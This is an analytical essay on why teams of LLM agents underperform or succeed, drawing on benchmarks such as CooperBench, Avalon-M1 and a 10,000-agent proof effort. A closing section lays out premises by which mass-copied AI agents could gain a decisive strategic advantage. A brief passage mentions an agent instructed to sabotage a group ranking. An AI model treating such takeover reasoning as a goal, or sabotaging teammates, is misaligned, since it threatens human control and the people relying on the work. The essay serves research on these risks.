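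Even a verifier that is accurate overall may not help a team when its vote can change the result. If four of five agents agree, one more vote changes nothing, so a verifier matters only when the vote is close. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) found that several verifiers from the same source as the answers were less accurate on those close votes. One verifier from a different model also did harm.

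An external check brings in evidence that the agent that did the work didn't have. A copy of that agent can do this by running a test, opening a source or repeating a measurement. In the experiments in *one axis no brake*, debate turned a mistake that most agents shared into a confident consensus, and adding agents or using more varied models did not prevent this. Giving the agents new information before they revised their answers helped, but filtering the revisions afterwards did not.

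If every copy has made the same mistake, an external check can reveal that the answer is wrong, even though it can't supply a correct one. The agents can then try something else instead of building on the wrong answer.

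## Weak agreement and task structure as rival explanations

Errors shared by copies of a model explain why extra agents catch few mistakes, but not why two agents would do worse than one, because a single agent makes the same errors. When a team does worse than a single agent, the two main possible explanations are that its agents did not agree and that the task was hard to divide.

### A test for each cause

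Suppose five agents write the maths library and pass fewer tests than one agent would. Now imagine a second run in which every agent knows the team's plan, the division of work, the conventions and the current state of every file, without spending any time or tokens to find out. Any part of the loss that would disappear in the second run is due to weak agreement, and the rest has other causes, the most important being task structure.

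If S is the single agent's score, T the team's score and T* the score the team would reach with free agreement, then

S − T = (T* − T) + (S − T*).

The first bracket is the loss from weak agreement. The second is negative if the team would beat the single agent, as teams did on Finance-Agent. Researchers have to rule out two further causes before they can attribute the second bracket to task structure.

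| Cause | The loss would vanish if | Example on the maths library |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agreement | Every agent had the plan, division of work, conventions and current state for free | Five functions treat missing values in five ways |
| Task structure | No part needed another part's results | Four agents wait while one writes a chain of functions |
| Thinner budgets | Each agent had as many tokens as the single agent | Agents run out of tokens before testing their functions |
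| Shared errors | The agents' mistakes were independent | The reviewer misreads the specification just as the author did |

Under this definition, five agents in perfect agreement could let one write the whole library while the others did nothing, so with enough tokens they need never do worse than a single agent. Task structure can stop a team from being faster or better than a single agent, but it makes the team worse only if something leads the agents to divide work that one agent should have done. An orchestrator can cause such a division, as on PlanCraft's diorite wall task, and the agents may all agree on its bad plan.

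Heng's theorem applies when no agent on the team has the deciding fact. If the agents' combined contexts contain that fact and the team still fails, the fault is in how the agents communicate.

### The case for weak agreement

To blame a loss on weak agreement, one has to show that a single agent could do the work and that the team had enough budget. The records should also show agents disagreeing, and supplying the missing agreement should remove the loss. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on all but the last point.

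Each of their 652 tasks requires adding two features to one of twelve open-source libraries. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines each, and for each task people had written a joint solution that passes both sets of tests. In 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so somebody has to reconcile them.

In the solo condition, one agent writes both features. In the team condition, two copies of the agent work in separate versions of the code. Each is shown only its own feature but can message the other at any time. Software then merges the two versions, resolves trivial conflicts and runs the tests for both features.

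| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Overall, the pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than the single agents, or 41% fewer after adjusting for difficulty. The paper's abstract gives 30%, which matches neither figure. A shortage of actions is unlikely to be the cause, because each agent could take up to 100, so a pair had twice as many as a single agent.

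In one of the failed tasks, two agents were extending a function that groups a list by some attribute, such as city. One had to add an option for case-sensitive grouping and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, almost entirely about which lines each would edit. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options, and it reported that case-sensitive grouping was on by default. The default should have been off, and neither agent noticed the mistake.

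This seems to have been typical. The agents often agreed on where to edit without agreeing on what the code should do. Messages reduced merge conflicts, and pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. But messages did not raise the success rate, which averaged 17.1% with them and 17.6% without.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, and in 26% communication itself failed, for example because an agent didn't answer a question. All three categories are failures of coordination, so the percentages don't show how many runs failed only because an agent wrote faulty code. Pairs of GPT-5 agents failed 469 tasks, and the single agent had solved at least 132 of these (28%).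 The rest may have been too hard for the model, whether alone or in pairs.

Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents lack social intelligence. However, neither agent in *CooperBench* could see the other's code or test the merged version, and human programmers might also struggle under those restrictions. Carlini's sixteen agents merged their work as they went and could usually resolve the conflicts. *CooperBench* is therefore good evidence that weak agreement causes losses, but the size of the loss applies to teams whose agents can't see each other's code or test the merged version.

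Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, supply evidence on the remaining point. Their system turns recurring problems between agents into rules that software enforces, such as requiring a review and up-to-date tests before anyone merges a changed interface. On 47 *CooperBench* tasks attempted with the same model, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13 and a pair using Relic 28. Taking Relic's score as an estimate of T*, the loss of 13 tasks splits into

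(28 − 13) + (26 − 28) = 15 − 2.

By this estimate, weak agreement accounts for the whole loss. But Relic also scores possible actions to choose what each agent does next, so better scheduling may account for some of the 15 tasks.

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues gave new agents, working on other software, the rules from earlier projects. The agents passed 25.4% of behaviour tests with no rules, 34.6% with the rules as text and 41.2% when software also enforced them, which shows that knowing the rules is not enough. Similarly, most of Heng's teams overspent a shared limit even when every agent could see the count.

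Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 *CooperBench* tasks as broken. If broken tasks fail no matter who attempts them, including them makes the success rates in the table too low but doesn't change the proportional loss.

### Agreement with no work to divide

Some experiments test whether agents can agree when they have no other task. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a number between 0 and 50. The agents had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of these numbers and had no reason to prefer any of them. Each round, every agent saw all the others' proposals and reasons, and the game ended once two thirds voted to stop.

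The agents reached a valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, and most failures were timeouts. A simple rule, such as switching to the lowest number anyone proposed in the first round, would have solved the game, but the agents had no common rule. With Qwen3-14B, the larger of two models, mentioning in the instructions that some agents might be malicious lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

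Classical algorithms can guarantee agreement as long as fewer than a third of the agents are malicious. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language-model agents can fail to agree even below that threshold, but that adding a filter from one of these algorithms restored agreement when every agent could message every other. The agents therefore lacked a procedure that ordinary software can provide.

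Stronger models agree easily when agreement is the whole task. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed 4 to 16 agents in networks where each could message only its neighbours. When all agents had to choose the same value, 0 or 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded every time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time. When each agent had to join a different group from all its neighbours, the rates fell to 58% and 62%. An agent that saw the whole network could solve this second task by assigning each agent in turn a group that none of its neighbours had. The teams sometimes settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, or their agents followed different strategies without telling each other.

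With 100 agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash almost never succeeded on any of the five tasks. This can exaggerate how badly the agents did, because a single wrong answer fails the whole network. If each agent is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are right 44% of the time in a network of 16 but only 0.6% of the time in a network of 100.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) came close to supplying free agreement directly. Ten copies of a model held 100 pieces of information between them, and each agent's tasks needed four of the pieces. A public directory listed who had what, sending information carried no penalty, and the agents' instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting everything it lacked, sending everything requested and submitting finished tasks immediately. The table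 gives the models' results as percentages of that number.

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 teams fell 83 points short of the program, but the gap shrank by 78 points when software delivered the information. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, as they shared what they had but were poor at requesting and submitting.

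Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withhold information even when they lose nothing by helping. This conclusion fits o3 better than o3-mini, whose copies answered 94.6% of requests from other copies. The o3-mini score fell from 50% to 17% only when software requested every missing piece of information from every copy that held it, each round. The copies may have struggled to handle so many requests rather than chosen to withhold information.

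Most of these models are old, and newer ones appear to coordinate better. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports scores of up to 21.93 out of 25 in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The previous best for language models was 17.5. Weaker models scored lower. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning by several embodied agents, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84.8% of cases, but the success rate across all the models tested fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

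### The case for task structure

To support task structure as the explanation, a shortfall must persist when agents have little left to agree on, and must change when the dependencies change. The first experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, in which software assigned the work, comes close to this. Every function had a written name, inputs and expected behaviour, and each round the agents saw the owner and status of all twenty functions. They therefore didn't have to work out most of the plan, division of work, conventions and current state themselves.

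Even so, their average speedup on the highly serial projects was about half that on the highly parallel ones. Their speedup on the serial projects was also within 0.12 of the maximum the critical path allows, so perfect agreement could have added very little. This is strong evidence that task structure limits speed, whichever model the agents run on.

It is harder to show that task structure determines the quality of a team's work. *TeamBench* (2026) compares single agents with teams whose members have separate, enforced roles. On the same tasks, the team scored 20.0 points higher than the single agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2.2 points higher with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.6 points lower with Gemma 4 31B. Task structure alone can't explain these differences, because the tasks and roles did not change. The scores are all multiples of 1/90, so Gemma's loss was probably five tasks out of 90. That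 loss may be due to chance, but Sonnet's gain of about 18 tasks is less likely to be.

### Dividing one shortfall

Mieczkowski and colleagues' two experiments allow a rough division of a shortfall in speed. The teams had two to five agents, so if speed grew in proportion to the number of agents, the median speedup would be 3.5. The actual median was 1.36 when software assigned the work and 0.88 when agents chose their own. The shortfall of 3.5 − 0.88 = 2.62 splits into three parts:

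- the serial ceiling, which is 3.5 minus the median speedup that the dependencies allow
- execution losses, which are that median minus 1.36, and come from things like waiting for the slowest agent
- allocation losses, which are 1.36 − 0.88 = 0.48, and come from agents having to agree on who does what

The dependencies allow a median speedup of 1.55 when calculated by Amdahl's law, and 2.0 when calculated from the critical path, assuming in the second case that every function takes equally long.

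| Method | Serial ceiling | Execution losses | Allocation losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | 1.95 (74%) | 0.19 (7%) | 0.48 (18%) |
| Critical path | 1.50 (57%) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.48 (18%) |

By either method, task structure accounts for more than half of the shortfall, and disagreement over who does what for about a fifth. But the proportions depend on subtracting speedups. Dividing them gives

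3.5/0.88 = (3.5/2.0) × (2.0/1.36) × (1.36/0.88) ≈ 1.75 × 1.47 × 1.55,

which makes allocation look nearly as important as the serial ceiling.

The medians are also a poor basis for a precise division because each one pools three models, three dependency structures and four team sizes. The median run might be a pair of agents on a parallel project in one experiment and five agents on a serial project in the other, so the difference between the medians isn't any particular team's loss. The gap between the two experiments was widest on the highly parallel projects, where 0.48 probably understates the allocation loss. The figures also leave out the self-organised runs that timed out.

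This division covers only speed. Failed tests rose nearly fivefold when agents chose their own work, so weak agreement harmed quality much more than we would expect from its share of the lost time.

### When agents agree too readily

A readiness to agree can make agents more likely to settle on a wrong answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had information from NASA's ranking. The agents answered separately, discussed for four rounds and then voted. A second task was about surviving at sea, and a third about choosing a student president. The table shows how far the rankings were from the correct ones, so lower numbers are better.

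| Task | One expert alone | Four experts | One expert and three others who know who the expert is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

Four experts did about as well as one, so discussion itself did little harm. The loss appeared when three agents lacked the expert's information and treated the expert's ranking as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heater up the list, explaining that the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument and proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise.

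On the Moon task, teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert (r = 0.55), and teams that deferred more did better (r = −0.44). Larger teams fell further behind on all three tasks. An automatically improved prompt that told agents to copy the expert exactly reduced the error on the Moon task from 23.2 to 16.8, but the expert's error alone was 13.6.

By the definition above, this loss is due to weak agreement, because it vanished when all four agents had the same information. But encouraging consensus would probably have made the loss worse, because the agents lacked shared information and were already too willing to settle on a shared answer. That willingness did, however, keep a single agent with instructions to sabotage the ranking from doing much damage.

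These three tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both now old. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different, mostly newer models on five question-answering benchmarks. They report that the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, defined as whichever agent did best on each question, but nobody could know in advance which agent that would be. On four of the benchmarks, the teams scored close to the single model that did best overall (86.0% against 86.5%, 76% against 78%, 51% against 52% and 28% against 29%). With 100 questions per benchmark, those differences are well within chance. The team did clearly worse only on MATH-500, where it scored 63.0% against 73.5% and three of its four members were much weaker than the best.

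In a team of copies, no member is more capable than the rest, but one may have seen decisive evidence that the others haven't. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' security incident, the lead overruled the analyst that had seen such evidence and named the right machine.

Agreement can also waste effort when agents are searching for one good answer. If ten agents all choose the most promising approach to a proof and it does not work, all ten fail, whereas ten different approaches would have given them ten chances.

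### Why the two causes multiply

The more the parts of a task depend on one another, the more the agents have to agree on. Suppose m decisions on the maths library affect more than one agent, and for each decision the agents make matching choices with probability q. If a single mismatch spoils the library, the chance of success is

q^m.

| Shared decisions (m) | q = 0.95 | q = 0.99 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
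| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 100% |

With 20 shared decisions and q = 0.95, the team fails 64% of the time. Perfect agreement would prevent all of these failures, but so would a task with no shared decisions. Each cause is in that sense responsible for the whole loss, so their shares can't add up to 100%. *AgentsNet* reports a similar pattern. The same copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet always agreed on a single value but often failed when each agent's choice had to fit with those of all its neighbours.

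The causes are also linked because agents can share a decision only after one of them has made it, even if sharing takes no time or effort. Suppose one agent needs five minutes to work out how the library should treat missing values. The other four can wait, which adds to the serial share, or guess, which lowers q. A team can therefore reduce its losses from weak agreement by accepting more serial work, or reduce serial work by accepting more of those losses.

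It is easier to tell whether weak agreement or task structure limits a system's speed than to tell which one lowers its quality. Even with perfect agreement (q = 1), writing a chain of sixteen functions takes as long as writing sixteen functions one after another. The task alone can therefore limit speed, but when quality falls below a single agent's, the cause nearly always includes some failure to agree or a poor decision to divide the work.

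### An experiment that varies both

To measure how the causes interact, researchers would have to vary them separately. They could write several versions of one coding project with the same amount of work but with 0, 5 or 20 decisions that affect more than one agent. Teams would attempt each version under three conditions:

- without communicating
- with ordinary messages
- with software that gives every agent the plan, the conventions and the latest version of every file, without counting the time or tokens spent reading them

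The baselines would be a single agent with the team's total budget and the best of several separate attempts. Each agent would need enough tokens that doubling them did not change the results, to rule out smaller budgets per agent as the explanation. Repeating the experiment with a mixture of models would show how much shared errors affect the results.

If the effects of weak agreement and task structure add, free agreement should raise the score by the same amount in every version. If they multiply, it should raise the score most in the version with 20 shared decisions. Any remaining gap between a team with free agreement and the single agent would be due to the task or to dividing it badly.

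The experiment would need many runs. With 100 runs in each of four cells (few or many shared decisions, with and without free agreement), the standard error of the interaction could be as high as 10 percentage points, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Quadrupling the number of runs would halve the standard error.

Existing data could give a first indication, with little extra work, of whether the effects of weak agreement and task structure multiply. Mieczkowski and colleagues combined three dependency structures with two ways of assigning work, so they could report the loss for each structure and team size instead of pooling them. In *CooperBench*, the reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the tasks. If the effects multiply, pairs of agents should fall much further behind a single agent on those tasks than on the rest.

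## Whether larger, stronger and jointly trained teams escape the limits

The agents in most of these experiments had not been trained to work together, and few of the teams had more than twenty members. Training copies of a model as a team might help them agree, and a team of thousands can attempt work that would take a single agent decades. But neither training nor size changes which parts of a task depend on one another. If task structure sets the limit, a well-trained team should still gain little on work that is hard to divide.

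### Training copies on a shared reward

Avalon-M1, from November 2026, is a direct test of joint training. Zarov and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. The orchestrator and its specialists, all copies of one model, had shared files and a message board. Each attempt i earned one reward, R(i), which is the sum of everything its agents earned. Training compared it with the rewards of other attempts at the same task, in groups of sixteen. In its usual form, the comparison is

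A(i) = (R(i) − average R) / (standard deviation of R).

Every token that any agent wrote during attempt i then receives the same A(i), whatever that agent contributed.

Suppose sixteen teams write the maths library and finish an average of 12 functions, with a standard deviation of 3. For a team that finishes 18, A is 2. Training makes everything that team's agents wrote more likely, including the messages of an agent that only congratulated the others. But such messages also appear in teams that do badly, where training makes them less likely, so over enough attempts the effects should cancel. The signal is noisy, though, and Zarov and colleagues don't know whether the method would work for teams of hundreds.

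Other developers have avoided this problem. According to Zarov and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot trained only the orchestrator for its model Kimi K2.5 and kept the workers' weights fixed, because it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from the orchestrator's instructions or the workers' execution. Kimi K2.5 could direct up to a hundred workers.

A shared reward gives a team no reason to finish quickly, so Zarov and colleagues stopped each attempt after a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. A team that divided its work well could earn more reward before the limit. The researchers also penalised orchestrators for hiring fewer specialists than they were allowed, so team size during training is not evidence that large teams were useful.

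In coding, the copies mostly learned to divide programs among themselves less often, rather than to agree better on the boundaries between components. On projects that built software from scratch, the share of opening plans that divided the program into components for different agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent owned the code and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Over the same period, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

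### Where the trained team did better

The trained team, with up to eight specialists, beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points (p = 0.03). More than half of the total gain came from two benchmarks, one of professional tasks and one of olympiad proofs.

The table shows percentage scores on seven of the benchmarks. In the last column, eight agents attempted the task without communicating, and another copy of the model read their work and chose one answer.

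| Work (benchmark) | One agent | Team | One agent with as many output tokens as the team | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Financial analysis (FrontierFinance) | 38.1 | 42.5 | 43.7 | 41.7 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
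| Changes to software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

The team improved mostly on knowledge work that agents can divide, as on Finance-Agent in Kim and colleagues' study. It showed no clear gain on coding. The scores are all multiples of 1/51 for changes to software and 1/89 for command-line jobs, so the team probably solved two fewer tasks on the first and six fewer on the second. Differences that small could be due to chance, but joint training did not produce a team of nine that codes noticeably better than one agent.

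Olympiad proofs are an exception to the pattern, since a proof is harder to divide than a research report. The team's score on them rose to 45.2% with four specialists and fell to 39.0% with eight. A single agent with the same number of output tokens did as well as the team of eight, so that team's gain probably came from longer work or more attempts, not from dividing the proof.

Zarov and colleagues gave the same team software to two models that had no such training. Nemotron 3 Super, built on the same base model as Avalon-M1, scored an average of 2.7 points lower as a team than alone, and a larger model called Inkling Small scored 5.2 points lower. Each did worse as a team on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. This suggests that training can turn a loss into a gain, but the researchers point out that the two models may have struggled with unfamiliar software rather than with coordination. The researchers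 also did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, and such an agent might have beaten the team.

The average score across all 16 benchmarks and four team sizes rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. One of the four sizes was a single agent, so this average doesn't show that training widened the team's lead.

### Similar scores in less time

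On the benchmarks where the team beat an ordinary single agent, a single agent with the team's token budget achieved about four fifths of the team's gain, but looking only at those benchmarks favours the team. Across all fourteen benchmarks with complete results, the team gained an average of 4.1 points over an ordinary agent. The agent with the larger budget gained 3.7 points, about nine tenths as much, and the eight separate attempts gained 3.3.

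The agent with the larger budget had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team, even if it already had a good answer. A better way of using the tokens might have raised its score further, so the small difference in quality gives little reason to prefer the team.

The difference in time was much larger. The single agent with the team's budget took three times as long as the team, for example 132 minutes instead of 48 on an olympiad problem. The eight separate attempts took about 1.8 times as long, because the selector had to wait for the slowest attempt and then read all eight. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from each run's records, assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens per second, to exclude delays from busy servers.

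A threefold speedup from nine agents is what Amdahl's law gives for perfectly coordinated agents when a quarter of the work is serial:

1/(0.25 + 0.75/9) = 3.

The team's records roughly fit this. On all but one of the benchmarks timed, between 26% and 50% of the tokens the team wrote were on the critical path, so it could have been at most two to four times as fast as one agent writing the same tokens in sequence. The exception was a set of medical questions that took less than three minutes. Hiring and coordination dominated there, and 65% of the tokens were on the critical path.

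Teams took time to get started, so they needed longer runs to outperform a single agent. With three minutes of research, they wrote worse reports than a single agent, but with five, ten or twenty minutes they wrote better ones. On research and engineering problems that ran for up to twelve hours, the single agent led for about the first 24 minutes. Teams with two and four specialists then overtook it and finished at 19.2% and 19.8%, compared with 18.5% for the single agent. The team with eight finished at 18.1%. These differences are small, and the largest team's extra members had not improved its result even after twelve hours.

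### More code on open-ended projects

Zarov and colleagues also measured how much code teams wrote as they grew. They fitted a power law,

lines of code ∝ N^β,

where N is the number of specialists. On projects with a fixed target, such as rewriting an existing library in another language, β was 0.31. On open-ended projects, where many different strategies could work, it was 0.66. Doubling the number of specialists therefore went with 24% more code on the fixed projects and 58% more on the open-ended ones.

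This fits the argument that a task's structure limits the team. Once a library meets its specification, more code adds nothing, but agents on an open-ended project can always try another approach. Agents communicated in much the same way on both kinds of project, and differences in working time did not explain the gap.

Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. Three agents that each write the same function produce three times as much code as one, and the result is worse. N also leaves out the orchestrator, which exaggerates how quickly the team grows. Zarov and colleagues calculate that if output were exactly proportional to the whole team, including the orchestrator, the fit would give β ≈ 0.73 instead of 1. Output on the open-ended projects may therefore have grown fairly close to proportionally with team size. The fits cover only one to eight specialists, and they warn that both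 exponents, and the difference between them, need to be confirmed with a better count of team size.

### Less cooperation in a stag hunt

Zarov and colleagues tested whether training a team on a shared reward makes it more cooperative in general by having copies of the model play a stag hunt. Eight agents each chose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare guaranteed four tokens, while a stag paid more, but only if at least six agents chose it. Everyone does best if all choose stag, so no agent has a reason to betray the others.

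During training, the share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% to 56%. Groups succeeded in an average of 2.97 of three rounds at first and 1.47 by the end. Meanwhile, the model's benchmark scores rose, and the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

The agents' written reasoning mentioned the safety of the hare more often but did not become more selfish. Agents that had seen one hunt fail also expected the next to fail. This caution can be self-fulfilling. If each of the other seven agents independently chooses stag with probability 0.56, the chance that at least five do is only 34%, so an agent that chooses stag will probably get nothing.

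The stag hunters understood the game and knew which outcome was best for all of them, but they lacked confidence that the others would act on it. An agent on a software project needs less trust because it can check whether a colleague has written a function by looking at the file. The fall in stag hunting therefore suggests that the trained teams' cooperation depended on being able to see what others had done, but it doesn't show that they agreed less about their work.

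Enforcement helped in a related game in which agents could contribute to a common fund. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and recovered only to about 50%. In another game, a crew was running out of air and needed two members to leave. After the last training step, two of 30 crews drew lots, but the result was not binding. Most of the agents chosen refused to leave, and nobody took their place.

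### Teams of up to a hundred agents

Nine agents are too few to show how a team of hundreds would behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. According to Zarov and colleagues, scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. A hundred agents working for a day put in a hundred times as many agent-hours as one agent, so the rise alone doesn't show that they gained from working together.

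The same tests support the idea that a team's best structure depends on the task. When a hundred agents with only messaging tools translated mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean, they organised themselves into two tiers, with about a dozen leading the rest. A team using the same model formed no hierarchy on a task about a knowledge base.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents currently work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear response. They have more trouble treating each other as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

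That study includes a comparison with agents that did not communicate, on a task that suits a large team. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of the study, describes how 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and could review each other's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million.

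The team found nearly thirteen times as many flaws for four times the tokens. But about half of the flaws it found were outside the core folders that the separate agents had instructions to search. Within those folders, both methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. So the team's main advantage was that it could choose where to look, and a single agent or better instructions might also have widened the search. Despite its much larger search, the team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. Someone who wanted to find as many flaws as possible would do well to use both methods.

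### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The largest team to produce a major result belongs to OpenAI. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether this was possible for about 90 years, and the question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in September 2026, and OpenAI also checked it in Lean.

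The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. While solving the problem, agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly one message for every 48,000 tokens. The effort didn't need every agent to communicate with every other. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one agent, most pairs never communicated.

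OpenAI's researchers coordinated much of the work themselves. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents and encouraged them to try different approaches. They also set some agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model during the effort.

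In this account, a large team did some of its work in sequence. The Euler solution took at least 50 of the 88 hours, which left at most about 38 for the agents that built on it. Adding agents to Navier–Stokes at the start would not have produced the Euler solution any sooner, though one of them might have found a route that didn't need it.

The agents also started from a good strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. Removing that flaw was still very hard, but it was a much narrower problem than the original question.

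OpenAI published no comparison with a single agent, and Zarov and colleagues report that nobody attempted one. A full comparison would be impossible in practice, because one agent writing 50 tokens per second would need more than 80 years to write 130 billion tokens. A more realistic baseline would be 10,000 agents that never communicate, with the same tools, hints and total number of tokens.

That baseline could be surprisingly strong. Suppose one agent working separately has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding the proof. If 10,000 agents make independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. The chance would be lower if the agents were copies that favoured the same approaches, and separate attempts would almost certainly fail if the proof needed several ideas that no agent was likely to find alone. The published facts show that a very large team can succeed at extremely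 hard work when a checker can confirm the result, but how much the agents' communication contributed is unknown.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

Some writers expect much more from large teams once each member is more capable than any human expert. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a collective superintelligence, a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind across many fields. He notes that such systems do best on problems that divide into separately checkable parts, and that copies with a common goal could avoid many of the conflicts in human organisations. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people focus too much on how clever each AI will be and too little on the consequences of its being digital. A company could copy its best worker, including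 everything that worker has learned, as many times as it could afford the computers to run the copies.

An argument from these ideas to a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world, needs five premises:

1. AI developers will build agents that outperform the best human experts at most intellectual work.
2. Whoever has one such agent can run a very large number of copies.
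3. The copies can combine their work, so that together they achieve far more than one of them could.
4. The technologies and other resources that bring power depend mainly on work the copies can do quickly.
5. Rivals can't build comparable teams, or defend themselves, in time.

The Navier–Stokes proof supports the first premise for parts of mathematics, but the premise is less clear for other work. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers. The second premise looks sound. OpenAI already runs 10,000 agents at once, and Quanta Magazine reports an estimate that the computation cost several million dollars. That is a small sum for a large company or a government.

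Nobody has good evidence on how well the third premise would hold at that scale. The answer depends heavily on how output grows with team size. If the exponents from Avalon-M1 held for 10,000 copies, the team would produce 17 times as much as one copy on fixed projects (10,000^0.31) and more than 400 times as much on open-ended ones (10,000^0.66). We have no reason to trust such a long extrapolation from teams of nine, especially one that measures output in lines of code. But it shows that a very large team can produce far more than one agent even with strongly diminishing returns.

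### Serial work and outside experiments

The main objection to the fourth premise is that more copies don't shorten work that has to happen in sequence or speed up outside processes. A clinical trial has to wait for patients to recover, and a chip factory takes years to build. Even a perfect team of researchers would have to wait for results before choosing the next experiment.

Suppose a project would take one agent ten years: three years of reasoning that must happen in sequence, five years of work that copies can share, and two years of waiting for experiments. With N copies that each work v times as fast, and no time lost to coordination, it takes

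3/v + 5/(vN) + 2 years.

| Change | Years | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 copies, each ten times as fast | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| The same, with the waiting cut to six months | 0.8 | 12.5 |

Almost all of the benefit from copying comes from the first few dozen agents. Faster agents also shorten the three years of sequential reasoning, but the two years of waiting soon make up most of the remaining time. After that, adding agents or making them faster has almost no effect.

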